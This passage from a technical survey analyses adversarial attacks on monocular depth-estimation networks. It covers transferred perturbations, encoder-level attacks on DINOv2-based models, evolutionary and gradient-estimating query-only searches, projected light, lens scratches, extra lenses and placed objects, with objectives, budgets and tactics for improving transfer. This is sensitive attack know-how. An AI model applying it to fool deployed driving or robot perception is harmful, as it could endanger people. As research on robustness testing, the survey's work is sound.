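| MI-FGSM, iterated with momentum | 32.87 | 10.58 | 22% |

The iterated attack was much stronger than the single-step attack when applied directly, but when transferred it was weaker in nine of the twelve pairs and tied in a tenth. It was stronger in the other two, both of which had ResNet-50 as the target.

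The usual explanation is that repeated steps overfit to the substitute, exploiting details that the target doesn't share. Perturbation size may also contribute. One step moves nearly every colour value by the full 16 levels, whereas repeated steps can reverse direction and leave many values well short of that limit.

Momentum makes such reversals less common. It improved the iterated attack in all twelve transfers, by 1.8 metres on average, and the iterated attack with momentum beat the single-step attack in eight of them. Because momentum slightly reduced the damage in direct attacks, an attacker who tuned the method only on the substitute would have left it out.

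Zhang and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size, so it isn't clear how much of the transferred error depends on the substitute's gradients. A change of 16 levels at every pixel might cause some error whatever its pattern. Anyone repeating the experiment should include that control, especially for the single-step attack.

### More varied networks, and patches

Mathew and colleagues ran a broader test on their six self-supervised networks, using universal perturbations at a scale of 0.05 and patches of 72 × 72 pixels, about 1% of a KITTI image. The table gives the rise in RMSE as a percentage of the clean error. SFM, DDVO, B2F and SCSFM are networks trained on video, and each range covers the attacks made on the other networks. They did not test whether patches made on B2F transfer.

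| Target | Own perturbation | Transferred perturbations | Own patch | Transferred patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | 35 | 2–11 | 43 | 1–23 |
| DDVO | 100 | 5–17 | 27 | 2–8 |
| B2F | 31 | 8–18 | 18 | 5–11 |
| SCSFM | 25 | 4–15 | 37 | 0–27 |
| Monodepth | 31 | 2–7 | 20 | 3–19 |
| Monodepth2 | 101 | 7–18 | 13 | 11–13 |

On average, a perturbation raised the error of the network it was made for by 54% and that of another network by just under 10%. On Monodepth2, the most effective perturbation transferred from another network raised the error to 5.8 metres, compared with 9.8 metres for the one made for Monodepth2. These effects are far smaller than those Zhang and colleagues measured, probably because the networks differed more and each perturbation had to work on every image.

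Patches did less damage to the networks they were made on, averaging 26%, but a larger share of it carried over to other networks, where the average was 11%. On Monodepth2, a patch made on the older Monodepth was almost as harmful as one made on Monodepth2 itself.

Some of this could come from covering part of the image, and the study did not include a plain patch for comparison. But the pattern clearly mattered for SCSFM. The patch made on Monodepth2 left SCSFM's error unchanged at 5.23 metres, while patches of the same size made on three other networks raised it to about 6.6 metres.

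Mathew and colleagues describe the black-box attacks as successful on all the networks, which is true if any increase in error counts, but the largest rise in the table, 27%, is only 1.4 metres of whole-image error. The much larger rise in a separate table of relative errors, 284% for B2F under DDVO's perturbation, is almost certainly a misprint. Both the error and the percentage are the same as those for DDVO under its own perturbation, and B2F's RMSE under DDVO's perturbation rose by only 17%.

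### Why an exact depth rarely transfers

Wong and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about transfer. Using Monodepth, Monodepth2 and PackNet, which uses 3D convolutions, they computed perturbations that made one network predict the whole scene slightly closer or farther, then applied them to the other networks. The perturbations did not transfer between PackNet and the other two. Between Monodepth and Monodepth2, which have similar designs and training losses, transfer got worse as the perturbation budget grew.

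These results fit with the others once the attacker's aim is taken into account. Let $t$ be the change in the depth map that the attacker wants. The change that actually occurs on the target is $e=at+r$, where $a$ is the fraction of the intended change that transfers and $r$ is everything else. If $r$ is unrelated to $t$, in the sense that the two are at right angles as vectors, then

$$\|e\|^2=a^2\|t\|^2+\|r\|^2,\qquad \|e-t\|^2=(1-a)^2\|t\|^2+\|r\|^2.$$

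An untargeted test measures something like $\|e\|$, the size of the change in the prediction. A targeted test measures $\|e-t\|$, the distance that remains between the prediction and the goal. Suppose a tenth of the intended change $t$ transfers, along with an unrelated change as large as $t$. The depth map then changes by about as much as the attacker wanted, so an untargeted test would show a strong effect. But the prediction ends up about a third farther from the goal than before the attack.

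This may also be why Wong and colleagues found that larger budgets transferred worse, because a larger perturbation can increase $r$ without increasing $a$. They suggest that the perturbations overfit to the substitute, which would have that effect.

The comparison between studies isn't entirely fair, because the largest budget Wong and colleagues used is probably only about a third of what Zhang and colleagues allowed. Zhang and colleagues' own targeted attacks are better evidence, because they used the same networks and budget as the untargeted ones. With momentum, direct targeted attacks pushed the objects 50 metres farther away on average, while transferred ones pushed them 5 metres. Transfer therefore kept about 10% of the effect, compared with 22% for untargeted attacks.

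The single-step attack was meant to make the objects appear farther away, but in eight of the twelve transfers it made them appear slightly closer on average. The same method had transferred well when the direction of the error didn't matter. Iterated attacks at least moved the objects the right way in all twelve pairs. Large untargeted errors are therefore a poor reason to choose a method when the attacker wants an error in a particular direction.

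Even with a physical attack, the direction of the depth error can depend on the target model. He and colleagues found that transferred lens scratches made DCPI-Depth predict greater distances but could make other networks predict shorter ones.

### Optimising against several networks

An attacker who doesn't know which network a device contains can optimise one perturbation against several candidates. With a target map $d_m^t$ for each network $f_m$, the objective is

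$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{m}\ell\big(f_m(x+v),\,d_m^t\big).$$

Wong and colleagues optimized a single perturbation against both Monodepth and Monodepth2. It rescaled both networks' predictions as accurately as perturbations made for each network separately, at every budget they tried. Perturbations that work on both networks therefore exist, even though those made for one fail to transfer to the other. An attack on one network doesn't optimize for the effect on the other.

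A simpler method is to compute a perturbation for each network and add the two. At the smallest budget, 0.002, the sum worked almost as well on each network as the perturbation computed for that network, but the effect weakened at larger budgets. Adding two perturbations can double the largest change to a pixel unless the attacker clips the sum, so a fair comparison requires checking the final size.

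Wong and colleagues suggest that optimising against a range of models might eventually give perturbations that transfer to any model. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the attack used the gradients of both networks it was scored on. This makes it a white-box attack on two models by the definitions used here. A transfer test would optimise on Monodepth and Monodepth2 and score the result on a network left out of the optimisation, such as PackNet.

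The closest evidence on transfer to unseen networks comes from *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), which tested patches against networks that estimate depth from two cameras. Patches that worked well on one network had little or no effect on others, and attacking an ensemble of networks brought no clear benefit. The paper reports that earlier work on monocular depth found the same. Attacking four stages of the stereo network at once, from feature extraction onwards, didn't help either.

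Joint optimisation is still worthwhile when the attacker can narrow the target down to a short list of models and has the weights of every one. The attacker then needs only one perturbation for the whole list, as long as the target is on it.

### Encoders that many models share

If a depth model uses a public encoder such as DINOv2 with its weights unchanged, an attacker who knows which encoder the model uses can get an exact copy of most of the target.

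This setting lies between white-box and black-box access. The attacker can compute gradients through the encoder but not through the head. The simplest method, EmbedAttack, pushes the encoder's output $E$ as far as possible from its clean value:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\big\|_2.$$

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* compares this with DepthPGD, which also uses the depth head. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the head was a single linear layer trained on the frozen encoder. The table gives the RMSE on NYU Depth v2 in metres.

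| Encoder | Clean | EmbedAttack | DepthPGD | Share of DepthPGD's added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 50% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 | 36% |
| DINO ViT-B | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 | 57% |

An attacker with no knowledge of the head achieved between about a third and somewhat more than half of the effect. Iterated attacks retained a smaller share when Zhang and colleagues transferred them between separately trained networks, though the datasets and models were quite different.

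More elaborate attacks have improved on this only a little. Silva and colleagues' 2025 attention attack used 250 steps, compared with 20 for EmbedAttack, and did slightly worse on ViT-S and slightly better on ViT-B. They discuss EmbedAttack as earlier work but leave it out of their depth comparison.

Pulfer and colleagues measure the change in the encoder's output by its direction rather than its distance. They subtract the average output $\mu$ over a set of training images and minimise the cosine similarity

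$$\cos\big(E(x+\delta)-\mu,\;E(x)-\mu\big).$$

Subtracting the average matters because some encoders' outputs all lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. Without this step, two very different images can have similar output vectors.

On DINOv2, this attack was nearly as harmful to segmentation as an attack that used the segmentation head. For ViT-S, it cut the overlap between predicted and true regions from 81.4% to 11.6%, while the attack through the head cut it to 9.2%. Pulfer and colleagues didn't test depth, where the other encoder attacks fell much further short of attacks that used the head. One possible reason is that a wrong segmentation label can't get any worse, while a depth error can keep growing if the attacker knows which features the head is most sensitive to.

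Attacking the encoder alone also gives no direct control over the depth the head predicts. Pulfer and colleagues describe a targeted variant that moves the encoder's output towards a chosen value. In principle, that value could be the encoder's output for a photograph of an empty road. If the match were close enough, any head on that encoder would then predict an empty road. They tested only the untargeted attack.

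#### When developers retrain the encoder

Encoder attacks depend on the target's weights staying close to the public ones. Pulfer and colleagues tested this by computing perturbations on public encoders and applying them to versions adapted for image classification. They adapted the encoders either with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, or with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

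With the original DINOv2 encoder, the attack cut classification accuracy to 0.2%. Accuracy under attack was only 10.4% after LoRA, but 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Two other encoders showed the same pattern, with 14% to 16% after LoRA and 84% to 87% after full fine-tuning. Retraining the whole encoder therefore removes most of the threat from this particular attack, even though the starting weights are public.

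Attacks also transferred unreliably between different public encoders. In a comparison of 18 encoders, attacks were more likely to transfer between two sizes of the same model, but often failed even then. Silva and colleagues found something similar when matching images with captions. Their attacks almost always succeeded on the transformer version of the image encoder CLIP, but when they tested the same images on the convolutional version, the correct caption dropped out of first place only about 6% of the time.

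Better optimisation can make attacks transfer much more effectively. Pulfer and colleagues allowed a stronger perturbation, with a typical pixel change of about 6 levels out of 255 instead of 2.5, and computed it on an encoder called iBOT. Plain PGD lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on DINOv2 only from 90.5% to 85.5%. Momentum lowered it to 80.0%, and the Structure Invariant Attack to 39.2%. In the white-box depth test by Belousov and colleagues, the Structure Invariant Attack had done less damage than PGD. A method's white-box score is again a poor guide to how well it transfers, and a weak transfer result with plain PGD doesn't show that the target is safe.

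#### What this means for Depth Anything

Published transfer tests on the Depth Anything models seem rare, so most of the evidence is indirect. The models' developers trained the DINOv2 encoder further. If that training has the same effect as the full fine-tuning in Pulfer and colleagues' experiment, perturbations computed on the public DINOv2 weights would lose most of their strength. That experiment used classification and didn't try the Structure Invariant Attack on the retrained encoders, so it may understate the risk.

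The trained Depth Anything weights are also public, which gives an attacker a better substitute. A product that uses one of these models unchanged is open to a full white-box attack, even if its maker publishes nothing. If the maker has frozen the Depth Anything encoder and added a private head, the attacker can still use EmbedAttack on the encoder. The attacker has to rely on transfer between different weights only if the maker has retrained the whole network. To estimate the risk then, a tester can attack the public version with momentum and with the Structure Invariant Attack, and measure the error that the resulting images cause in the retrained version.

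## Query-only attacks by evolutionary search

With query-only access, an attacker has to try changes to the input and compare the returned depth maps. In evolutionary search, the attacker generates a set of candidate changes, called the population, and scores each one from its depth map. The attacker then keeps the best candidates and uses them to create new ones. Each round is called a generation.

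The search doesn't need derivatives, so the steps between a candidate and its score can include a projector, a camera or a program that draws streaks of light. The drawback is the number of queries, since each candidate takes at least one.

### How the search finds better candidates

Purely random changes would rarely help, so evolutionary methods use what earlier candidates have revealed. Differential evolution takes its changes from the population itself. To alter candidate $\chi^i$, it picks two others, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and computes

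$$\psi_k=\chi_k^i+F\,(\chi_k^{r_1}-\chi_k^{r_2})$$

for some of the values $k$, leaving the rest unchanged. The constant $F$ sets the strength of the change. Early in the search the candidates differ widely, so the steps are large. As the candidates become more alike, the steps shrink and the search turns to fine adjustment.

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws new candidates from a probability distribution:

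$$x_k=m+\sigma y_k,\qquad y_k\sim\mathcal N(0,C).$$

The candidates form a cloud around the centre $m$. The step size $\sigma$ sets the cloud's size, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape. After scoring the candidates, the algorithm moves $m$ to a weighted average of the best ones, usually the better half, and stretches the cloud in the directions that brought improvement. If two values improve the score only when both increase, the cloud becomes long and narrow along the diagonal between them, so most new candidates change the two together. The step size grows while the centre keeps moving the same way and shrinks when successive moves cancel out.

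CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so an unknown scale in the depth maps makes no difference as long as it stays the same across queries.

For $n$ values, $C$ has $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries, which is 10 for four values but about 50 million for 10,000. The separable version, sep-CMA-ES, keeps only one width per value. This makes large searches practical, but the algorithm can no longer learn that two values should change together.

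Sampling is also less likely to find a useful direction when there are more values to adjust. GenAttack, an evolutionary attack designed for image classifiers, did poorly against depth models in tests by Cheng and colleagues. Attackers have therefore looked for ways to describe a large change with few numbers.

### Ten patterns on one object

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, Daimo, Ono and Suzuki (2021) describe their attack as the first on monocular depth estimation to search by querying the target network instead of relying on a substitute model. They altered only the surface of a chosen object and tried to make the network predict depth as if the object weren't there.

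The attack has two objectives. With $\rho(\chi)$ as the change that candidate $\chi$ makes to the image, $M$ as the object's region and $D^*$ as the target depth map, the search minimises both

$$J_1(\chi)=\sum_{p\in M}\big|f_p(x+\rho(\chi))-D^*_p\big|\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_2(\chi)=\|\rho(\chi)\|_2.$$

The first is the distance from the target depth map and the second is the size of the change. They conflict, because a fainter change usually has less effect. Adding them together would force the attacker to choose their relative weight in advance. Daimo and colleagues instead ran the search for many weightings at once. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the best values found so far, a candidate's score is

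$$g=\max\big(w_1|J_1-z_1|,\;w_2|J_2-z_2|\big),$$

and lower is better. A large $w_1$ favours strong attacks, and a large $w_2$ favours faint ones. Similar weightings tend to have similar solutions, so the algorithm mostly combines candidates from neighbouring weightings. At the end of one run, the attacker has a range of solutions from faint to strong and can pick one.

To keep the search small, Daimo and colleagues used ten patterns of 8 × 8 pixels. The search adjusts the patterns and, for each block of the object's surface, chooses one of the ten or none. If each pattern holds one brightness change per pixel, a surface of 160 × 160 pixels requires 640 pattern values and 400 choices instead of 25,600 pixel values.

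With 100 candidates and a limit of 5,000 generations, the search could use up to 500,000 queries per scene, which would take almost 14 hours at ten queries per second. The actual number was probably lower, because each generation produces new candidates for only some of the weightings. *BadPart* had a limit of one million queries, but it produced a patch for many images, whereas this search produced a change to a single image. Daimo and colleagues did not try to reduce the number of queries, because they had in mind an outside tester working with the developer's permission.

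The attack was tested on 14 scenes. The indoor network was a 2016 convolutional model trained on NYU Depth v2, and the outdoor network was Monodepth2.

| Scene | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered room, three scenes | Box-shaped furniture, including a wardrobe and a refrigerator | Disappeared |
| Rendered room | Sofa | Moved back, though the change is hard to see |
| Rendered room | Dining table and chairs, altered only on top | Attack failed |
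| Rendered room, three scenes | Three of the first four objects, with a dining set added nearby | Depth changed despite the dining set |
| Indoor photograph | Table shelf | Disappeared |
| Indoor photograph | Door | Disappeared |
| Indoor photograph | Sofa | Attack failed |
| First street photograph | Car | Top and middle disappeared, bottom remained |
| Second street photograph | Car | Bonnet and cabin disappeared, front bumper remained |
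| Third street photograph | Car | Little change |

The attack changed the target's depth in nine of the eleven indoor scenes and two of the three outdoor ones. Daimo and colleagues set no threshold for success, so these results depend on their reading of the depth maps. They conclude that tall, rectangular objects are easiest to attack and thin, rod-like ones hardest. The dining set is weak evidence that thin objects are hardest, because its thin legs and chairs carried no perturbation.

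In both street scenes where the attack succeeded, the lowest part of the car still appeared in the predicted depth map. This would make sense if Monodepth2, like the older MonoDepth that van Dijk and de Croon tested, relies on where an object meets the ground. All the photographs came from the networks' training data, so the results provide little evidence of how the attack works on new images.

Daimo and colleagues also pasted two of Mathew and colleagues' universal patches into the street scenes, and neither changed the depth maps. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The patches were designed to work on any image, while the evolutionary search optimised its pattern for each scene separately, so the result doesn't show that evolutionary search is stronger than an attack with gradients.

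### Projected light

Daimo and Ono used evolutionary search to design patterns for a video projector in *Projection-Based Physical Adversarial Attack for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023, first appeared in 2022). To save computation, they used multi-fidelity evaluation, which combines quick, rough scores with more accurate ones. In both simulated and real scenes, the projected light made a network overestimate the distance to objects.

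The effect was weaker in the real scenes. Kusakabe and colleagues attribute this to the simulator used to design the patterns, which couldn't fully reproduce surface reflectance, room light and camera noise. In their December 2025 study, they scored every candidate pattern in the real scene. The system projected the pattern onto the object, photographed the result and passed the photograph to the depth network. The score was the difference between the returned depth map and the network's prediction for the same scene without the object. The score therefore reflected any distortion from the projector, the surface or the camera.

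The scene was a one-twelfth-scale model room. Kusakabe and colleagues used sep-CMA-ES to adjust each colour value separately. They set the population to $4+\lfloor3\ln n\rfloor$, where $n$ is the number of values, so the reported populations of 28 to 32 imply between about 3,000 and 16,000 values. Multiplying population by generations gives 24,000 to 54,400 trials per attack. At one trial per second, the longest search would take about 15 hours, and the camera, object and room lighting would have to stay the same throughout.

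To measure the result, they defined a presence rate over the object's region $R$:

$$e=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p\in R}\frac{|\hat D_p^{\text{attack}}-\hat D_p^{\text{back}}|}{|\hat D_p^{\text{clean}}-\hat D_p^{\text{back}}|},$$

where $\hat D^{\text{back}}$ is the predicted depth of the background. A value of 1 means the object is fully present in the depth map, and 0 means it has vanished. An unknown scale and shift cancel if they are the same in all three depth maps, so the measure can also suit relative-depth models.

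In a direct test, scoring patterns in the real scene worked better than scoring them in simulation. A pattern optimised in simulation made the right half of a locker vanish in the simulator but had much less effect when projected. A pattern optimised in the real scene had about as much effect there as the first pattern had in simulation.

Kusakabe and colleagues also compared sep-CMA-ES with the earlier method of combining a few small patterns, running each for 900 generations of 28 candidates in the real scene. Sep-CMA-ES reached a lower presence rate and removed more of the locker. A smaller search therefore does not always do better, possibly because the small set of patterns excluded the most effective ones. The two methods also used different algorithms, so the number of values searched may not be the only cause.

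The attack also worked on low objects, which had been difficult for the earlier projection attack. It erased the left half of a gas stove from the depth map and nearly all of a sofa, leaving only an armrest that received no light.

The last test used the small version of Depth Anything V2. The search ran for 1,700 generations, about twice as many as in the other tests, and reached a presence rate of 0.312. Except at the locker's edges, the model predicted the depth of the wall behind the locker instead of the locker's own depth. This is some of the best evidence that a query-only search can work on a fairly recent depth model, but it comes from one object in one scene.

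The projected patterns were bright and easy to see. The search started from light at full brightness, so the presence rate under plain white light would be a natural control to show how much of the effect came from the pattern. Detailed digital patches can also blur when projected, so Wen, Yan and colleagues (2024) simplified their projected patch to a grey pattern in *DepthCloak*.

### Four numbers for a scratched lens

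The lens-scratch attack by He and colleagues searches a far smaller space, consisting of only the angles and offsets of two scratches. A program draws the streaks of light that the scratches would produce, and a depth network predicts the distance to the target vehicle in each frame. The score is the vehicle's mean predicted depth, averaged over a sequence of 3 to 20 frames because the same scratches have to work for the whole sequence. CMA-ES lowers this average to make the vehicle appear closer, or raises it to make it appear farther away.

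The search used its 100 evaluations on five generations of 20 candidates. On the nuScenes driving data, it shifted vehicles up to 32% closer on md4all and up to 36% farther away on DCPI-Depth, both in night scenes. These figures exclude the errors the networks made without an attack. At night, md4all already placed vehicles 13.9% too far away, so the 32.4% shift left them about 18.5% too close on average. DCPI-Depth already placed them 2.9% too far away, so the attack brought the total to about 39% too far.

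Most of the effect appeared very early in the search. He and colleagues also tried a budget of 20 evaluations on Monodepth2, which is a single generation, so the algorithm could not use earlier results to choose new candidates. The best of those 20 candidates produced 95% of the full search's "closer" shift by day and 82% at night, and about 66% of its "farther" shift in both conditions. Because the search involves only four numbers, a small random sample already covers much of the useful range.

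Doubling the budget to 200 evaluations increased the "closer" shift at night from 29.1% to 33.4%. Differential evolution reached 33.3% with 360 evaluations. Particle swarm optimisation, in which candidates move towards the best positions found so far, reached 33.0% with 440. L-BFGS, an optimiser designed for smooth functions, reached only 28.6% with 450, probably because the score changes abruptly as a streak moves across the image.

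#### Testing scratches on other models

These results come from optimising and testing the attack on the same network. He and colleagues assume that the attacker scores candidates on a stand-in model, not the deployed system, so transfer tests give a better idea of what the attack would achieve.

The table shows the results of these tests for night scenes. Each figure is the larger of two shifts, one from scratches optimised to make the vehicle appear closer and one from scratches optimised to make it appear farther away. Negative values mean the vehicle appears closer.

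| Network used in the search | Effect on Monodepth2 | Effect on md4all | Effect on DCPI-Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | −28.9% | −16.3% | +10.6% |
| md4all | −19.1% | −31.8% | +12.7% |
| DCPI-Depth | −16.0% | −23.7% | +35.6% |

Transferred scratches shifted the prediction by 11% to 24%. Random scratches at night had average effects of −7.8%, −3.3% and +6.2% on the three networks, so the search evidently found something that carried over. However, the comparison favors the transferred scratches because it uses the larger of two results for them and an average for the random ones.

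He and colleagues also applied the scratches to three networks that detect vehicles in 3D from a single image. Scratches optimised on depth networks made the detectors miss 13% to 52% of the targets, but hardly changed the estimated distance of the vehicles that the detectors still found. Scratches optimised on the detector itself made it miss at most 1.4% of targets, partly because the search's score penalised missed vehicles.

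In recordings of an approaching car, the scratches worked best when the car was 15 to 30 metres away. In the strongest case, md4all's daytime prediction rose from about 20 metres to about 26. With the car's lights off at night, the average change for md4all was only 0.1%, which confirms that the streaks, not the scratched cover alone, caused the error.

### A lens that needs no search

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, placed an extra lens in front of the camera. They call the attack black-box, but it needs neither gradients nor queries. The attacker calculates the lens's effect from optics, and needs physical access to the camera and a good estimate of its focal length.

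The calculation assumes that predicted depth is inversely proportional to an object's size in the image. If the extra lens makes a car look half as large, the network should place it twice as far away. Zhou and colleagues first tested this by resizing all or part of an image before giving it to Monodepth2. The last column of the table shows the depth expected under this assumption.

| Change to the image | Clean depth (m) | Depth after change (m) | Expected depth (m) |
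|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image cropped to 0.8 | 21.08 | 16.44 | 16.86 |
| Whole image cropped to 0.6 | 21.08 | 14.00 | 12.65 |
| Part of image enlarged 2 times | 24.66 | 17.29 | 12.33 |
| Part of image enlarged 3 times | 24.66 | 11.37 | 8.22 |
| Part of image shrunk to 0.8 | 13.97 | 14.30 | 17.46 |
| Part of image shrunk to 0.6 | 13.97 | 14.78 | 23.28 |

The assumption works well for the whole image but badly when only part of it is shrunk. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth largely ignored an object's size when its position stayed the same, which may explain the difference. Cropping the whole image changes both an object's size and its distance below the image centre, so the two cues agree. Shrinking only the area around a car changes its size much more than its position.

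In physical tests, Zhou and colleagues report average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses, which make objects look smaller, and 29.84% for convex lenses, which make them look larger. These rates measure how far the predicted depth was from the depth the attacker intended, so lower is better for the attacker. The convex figure excludes cases where an object detector failed to find the car, often because the lens had blurred the image.

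A low error rate doesn't always mean that the attack worked. In one concave-lens test, a car stood 12 metres away and the target depth was 12.34 metres. The predicted depth was 11.67 metres without the lens and 11.39 with it. The error from the target was only 7.7%, but the lens had moved the prediction slightly in the wrong direction. The attack was more convincing with a stronger setting on a phone camera, where the prediction rose from 12.67 to 16.73 metres against a target of 17.60.

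### Ordinary objects in chosen positions

To make the network misjudge a target's depth, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *π-Jack*, placed an ordinary object, such as a pole, a ladder or a clump of grass, elsewhere in the scene. They did not alter the camera or the target. The attacker needs only query access to the depth network but must know the camera's focal length, position and orientation.

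To find where an object might affect the target's predicted depth, the attacker first removes one part of the image at a time, fills the gap with plausible background and records how much the prediction changes. This gives a map of influential regions similar to the one gradients would provide. The attacker then excludes places where an object couldn't stand or would block traffic.

Within the remaining area, particle swarm optimisation searches over the object's position and pose. If the pose consists of three angles, each candidate has six numbers, or five once the object has to stand on the ground. For a candidate at position $p$ in this search space with velocity $v$, the standard update is

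$$v\leftarrow\omega v+c_1r_1(p_{\text{own}}-p)+c_2r_2(p_{\text{all}}-p),\qquad p\leftarrow p+v.$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the best position this candidate has visited and $p_{\text{all}}$ is the best that any candidate has found. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly the candidate moves towards each position, the random numbers $r_1$ and $r_2$ vary that strength, and $\omega$ sets how much of its previous velocity it keeps.

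Each candidate's score is an average over 25 rendered images, showing five video frames under five lighting conditions, so scoring one candidate takes 25 queries. Zheng, Hu and colleagues don't give a total, but a swarm of 20 candidates running for 20 rounds would need 10,000 queries per object. They considered nine types of object with five variants each, so a full search could take many times more.

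The mean depth change on Monodepth2 was 14.75 metres in KITTI scenes with a digitally inserted object, and 10.14 metres in 200 real scenes with physical objects. Trees were the easiest targets, with a median change of 19.68 metres, and traffic signs were the hardest, with 10.15 metres. Flags and poles were the most effective objects, although poles cover little of the image. Zheng, Hu and colleagues suggest that the long shapes of flags and poles connect visually with distant trees and buildings.

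The digital scenes also worked on DepthHints and ManyDepth without a new search. The average change fell by only 2 metres on DepthHints and 3 metres on ManyDepth, which is unusually good transfer. This may be because the three networks rely on similar scene cues, but they are also closely related self-supervised models, so the test doesn't show that the attack would work on a model like Depth Anything.

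The measure makes the results look stronger in two ways. A tree or building may be far away, where a modest relative error amounts to many metres. The score also uses the absolute change in depth, so even randomly placed objects would have a positive average score, and the search's contribution is the difference between its score and that average. This also means that the attacker doesn't control whether the target appears closer or farther away. In one real scene, a traffic sign that hid the base of a tree made the tree appear farther away, while in another a ladder made a tree appear closer.

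## Query-only attacks that estimate gradients

An attacker with query-only access can estimate a gradient by making many small random changes to a single patch, recording how much each one changes the predicted depth, and combining the results. The attacker can then improve the patch with the same optimisers that a white-box attacker would use. Evolutionary search instead compares candidates and builds on the best of them.

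### From random trials to a gradient

Let $J(P)$ be the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the mean predicted depth over a patch $P$, and let $g$ be its unknown gradient. The attacker draws $n$ random patterns $u_i$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds each to the patch at a small strength $\sigma$. For small changes,

$$J(P+\sigma u_i)-J(P)\approx\sigma\,u_i\cdot g,$$

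so each trial measures the slope in one random direction. The estimate is the average of the patterns, each weighted by the change it caused:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[J(P+\sigma u_i)-J(P)\big]\,u_i.$$

Suppose the patch had only two colour values, with slopes of 3 and 1. The trials (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) would change the output in proportion to 4, 2, −2 and −4. Multiplying each trial by its change and averaging the four results gives the true gradient, (3, 1), with the trials that lowered the output contributing as much as those that raised it.

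The attacker could also estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time, but an 80 × 80 patch has 19,200 colour values, so each estimate would take more than 19,000 queries. With random trials, the attacker can choose how many queries to use for each estimate. Twenty trials give only a very rough estimate for that many values, but the resulting direction can still be useful if it is right slightly more often than wrong.

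In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used this method, known as natural evolution strategies (NES), against an image classifier. They both added and subtracted each random pattern, which makes the estimate less noisy, and passed the estimated gradient to PGD. The attack made the classifier choose a randomly selected wrong category for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. They report that earlier attacks, which estimated the gradient one pixel at a time, needed 100 to 1,000 times as many.

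Random search, by contrast, tries one change at a time, keeps it if the score improves and otherwise discards it. In the two-value example, it would accept the trial (+1, +1) and raise both values equally, even though the first affects the score three times as much. Its advantage is that it never keeps a change that lowered the score on the images it tested.

In the blog post *Adversarial Attack Causes Error Beyond Wrong Classification*, Zhaoyi Liu, who worked on the *BadPart* attack, expects random search to do poorly on depth models because the patches contain more pixels than those used against classifiers and because random search wastes much of the information in the model's responses. The results for *BadPart* only partly support the second reason.

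### How *BadPart* builds a patch

Cheng and colleagues designed *BadPart* to make a universal patch that increases the predicted depth of the area it covers. The patch starts as vertical stripes, each in a random colour whose red, green and blue channels are either fully on or fully off.

The attack then improves one small square of the patch at a time, an idea taken from Square Attack, a random search designed for classifiers. In an 80 × 80 patch, the first squares each cover 2.5% of the area, or about 160 pixels, so each gradient estimate involves 480 values instead of 19,200. The area of each square halves after 100, 500, 1,500, 3,000 and 5,000 squares, and the last squares each cover about 5 pixels.

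For the first 100 squares, the location is random. After that, the attack favours parts of the patch that already cause large errors. It computes the mean error at each pixel over five validation images, smooths this error map with a filter as wide as the square, and divides it by its largest value. If $m_z$ is the result at location $z$, the probability of choosing that location is

$$\Pr(z)=\frac{e^{m_z}}{\sum_{z'}e^{m_{z'}}}.$$

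If every $m_z$ lies between 0 and 1, the most likely location is at most 2.7 times as likely as the least likely one. The preference is therefore mild unless parts of the patch have negative errors.

Next, the attack picks a random training image and tries 20 random noise patterns on the square. Each pattern raises or lowers each colour value in the square by $\epsilon$, which starts at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score $\Delta_i$ of pattern $i$ is the change it causes in mean error. Both errors use the same black-patch reference, which cancels for depth models, so $\Delta_i$ is the change in mean predicted depth.

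Cheng and colleagues adjust these scores before using them as weights. They divide the positive scores by the largest positive score and the negative scores by the size of the most negative one. They then divide each group by the number of scores in it:

$$w_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{n_+\max_j\Delta_j}\ \text{ if }\Delta_i>0,\qquad w_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{n_-\,|\min_j\Delta_j|}\ \text{ if }\Delta_i<0.$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative scores. The weighting is meant to stop the larger group, or the group with the larger scores, from dominating the estimate. But it can give the trial with the smallest effect the largest weight in magnitude. For example, if four trials score +4, +2, +1 and −0.5, their weights become 0.33, 0.17, 0.08 and −1. The result can therefore point in quite a different direction from the ordinary NES estimate.

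The attack rescales the weighted sum of the noises to a fixed length and uses it as the gradient. It then updates the square with Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and adapts the step size for each value.

Finally, the attack measures the mean error of the updated patch on the five validation images. If the error is the highest so far, the attack takes another step on the same square with a new training image. Otherwise, it moves to another square. If no step on the previous square set a new highest error, it also reduces $\epsilon$ by 2%.

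The published algorithm doesn't undo a step that fails the validation test, so the patch can get worse for a while, unlike in random search. Because the record never falls, each square then gets only one step until the patch recovers.

### Counting the queries

One step takes 26 queries: 20 for the trials, one for the training image with the unchanged patch, and five for validation. The error map for the next square needs no more queries, because the last validation test already produced the necessary depth maps. The predictions for the black patch never change, so they add at most 105 queries over the whole attack, one for each training and validation image.

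Cheng and colleagues don't say which of these queries their totals include. If they include all 26 queries per step, a million queries allow about 38,500 steps. If they include only the 20 trials, a million queries allow 50,000 steps, and the attack actually makes 1.3 million queries.

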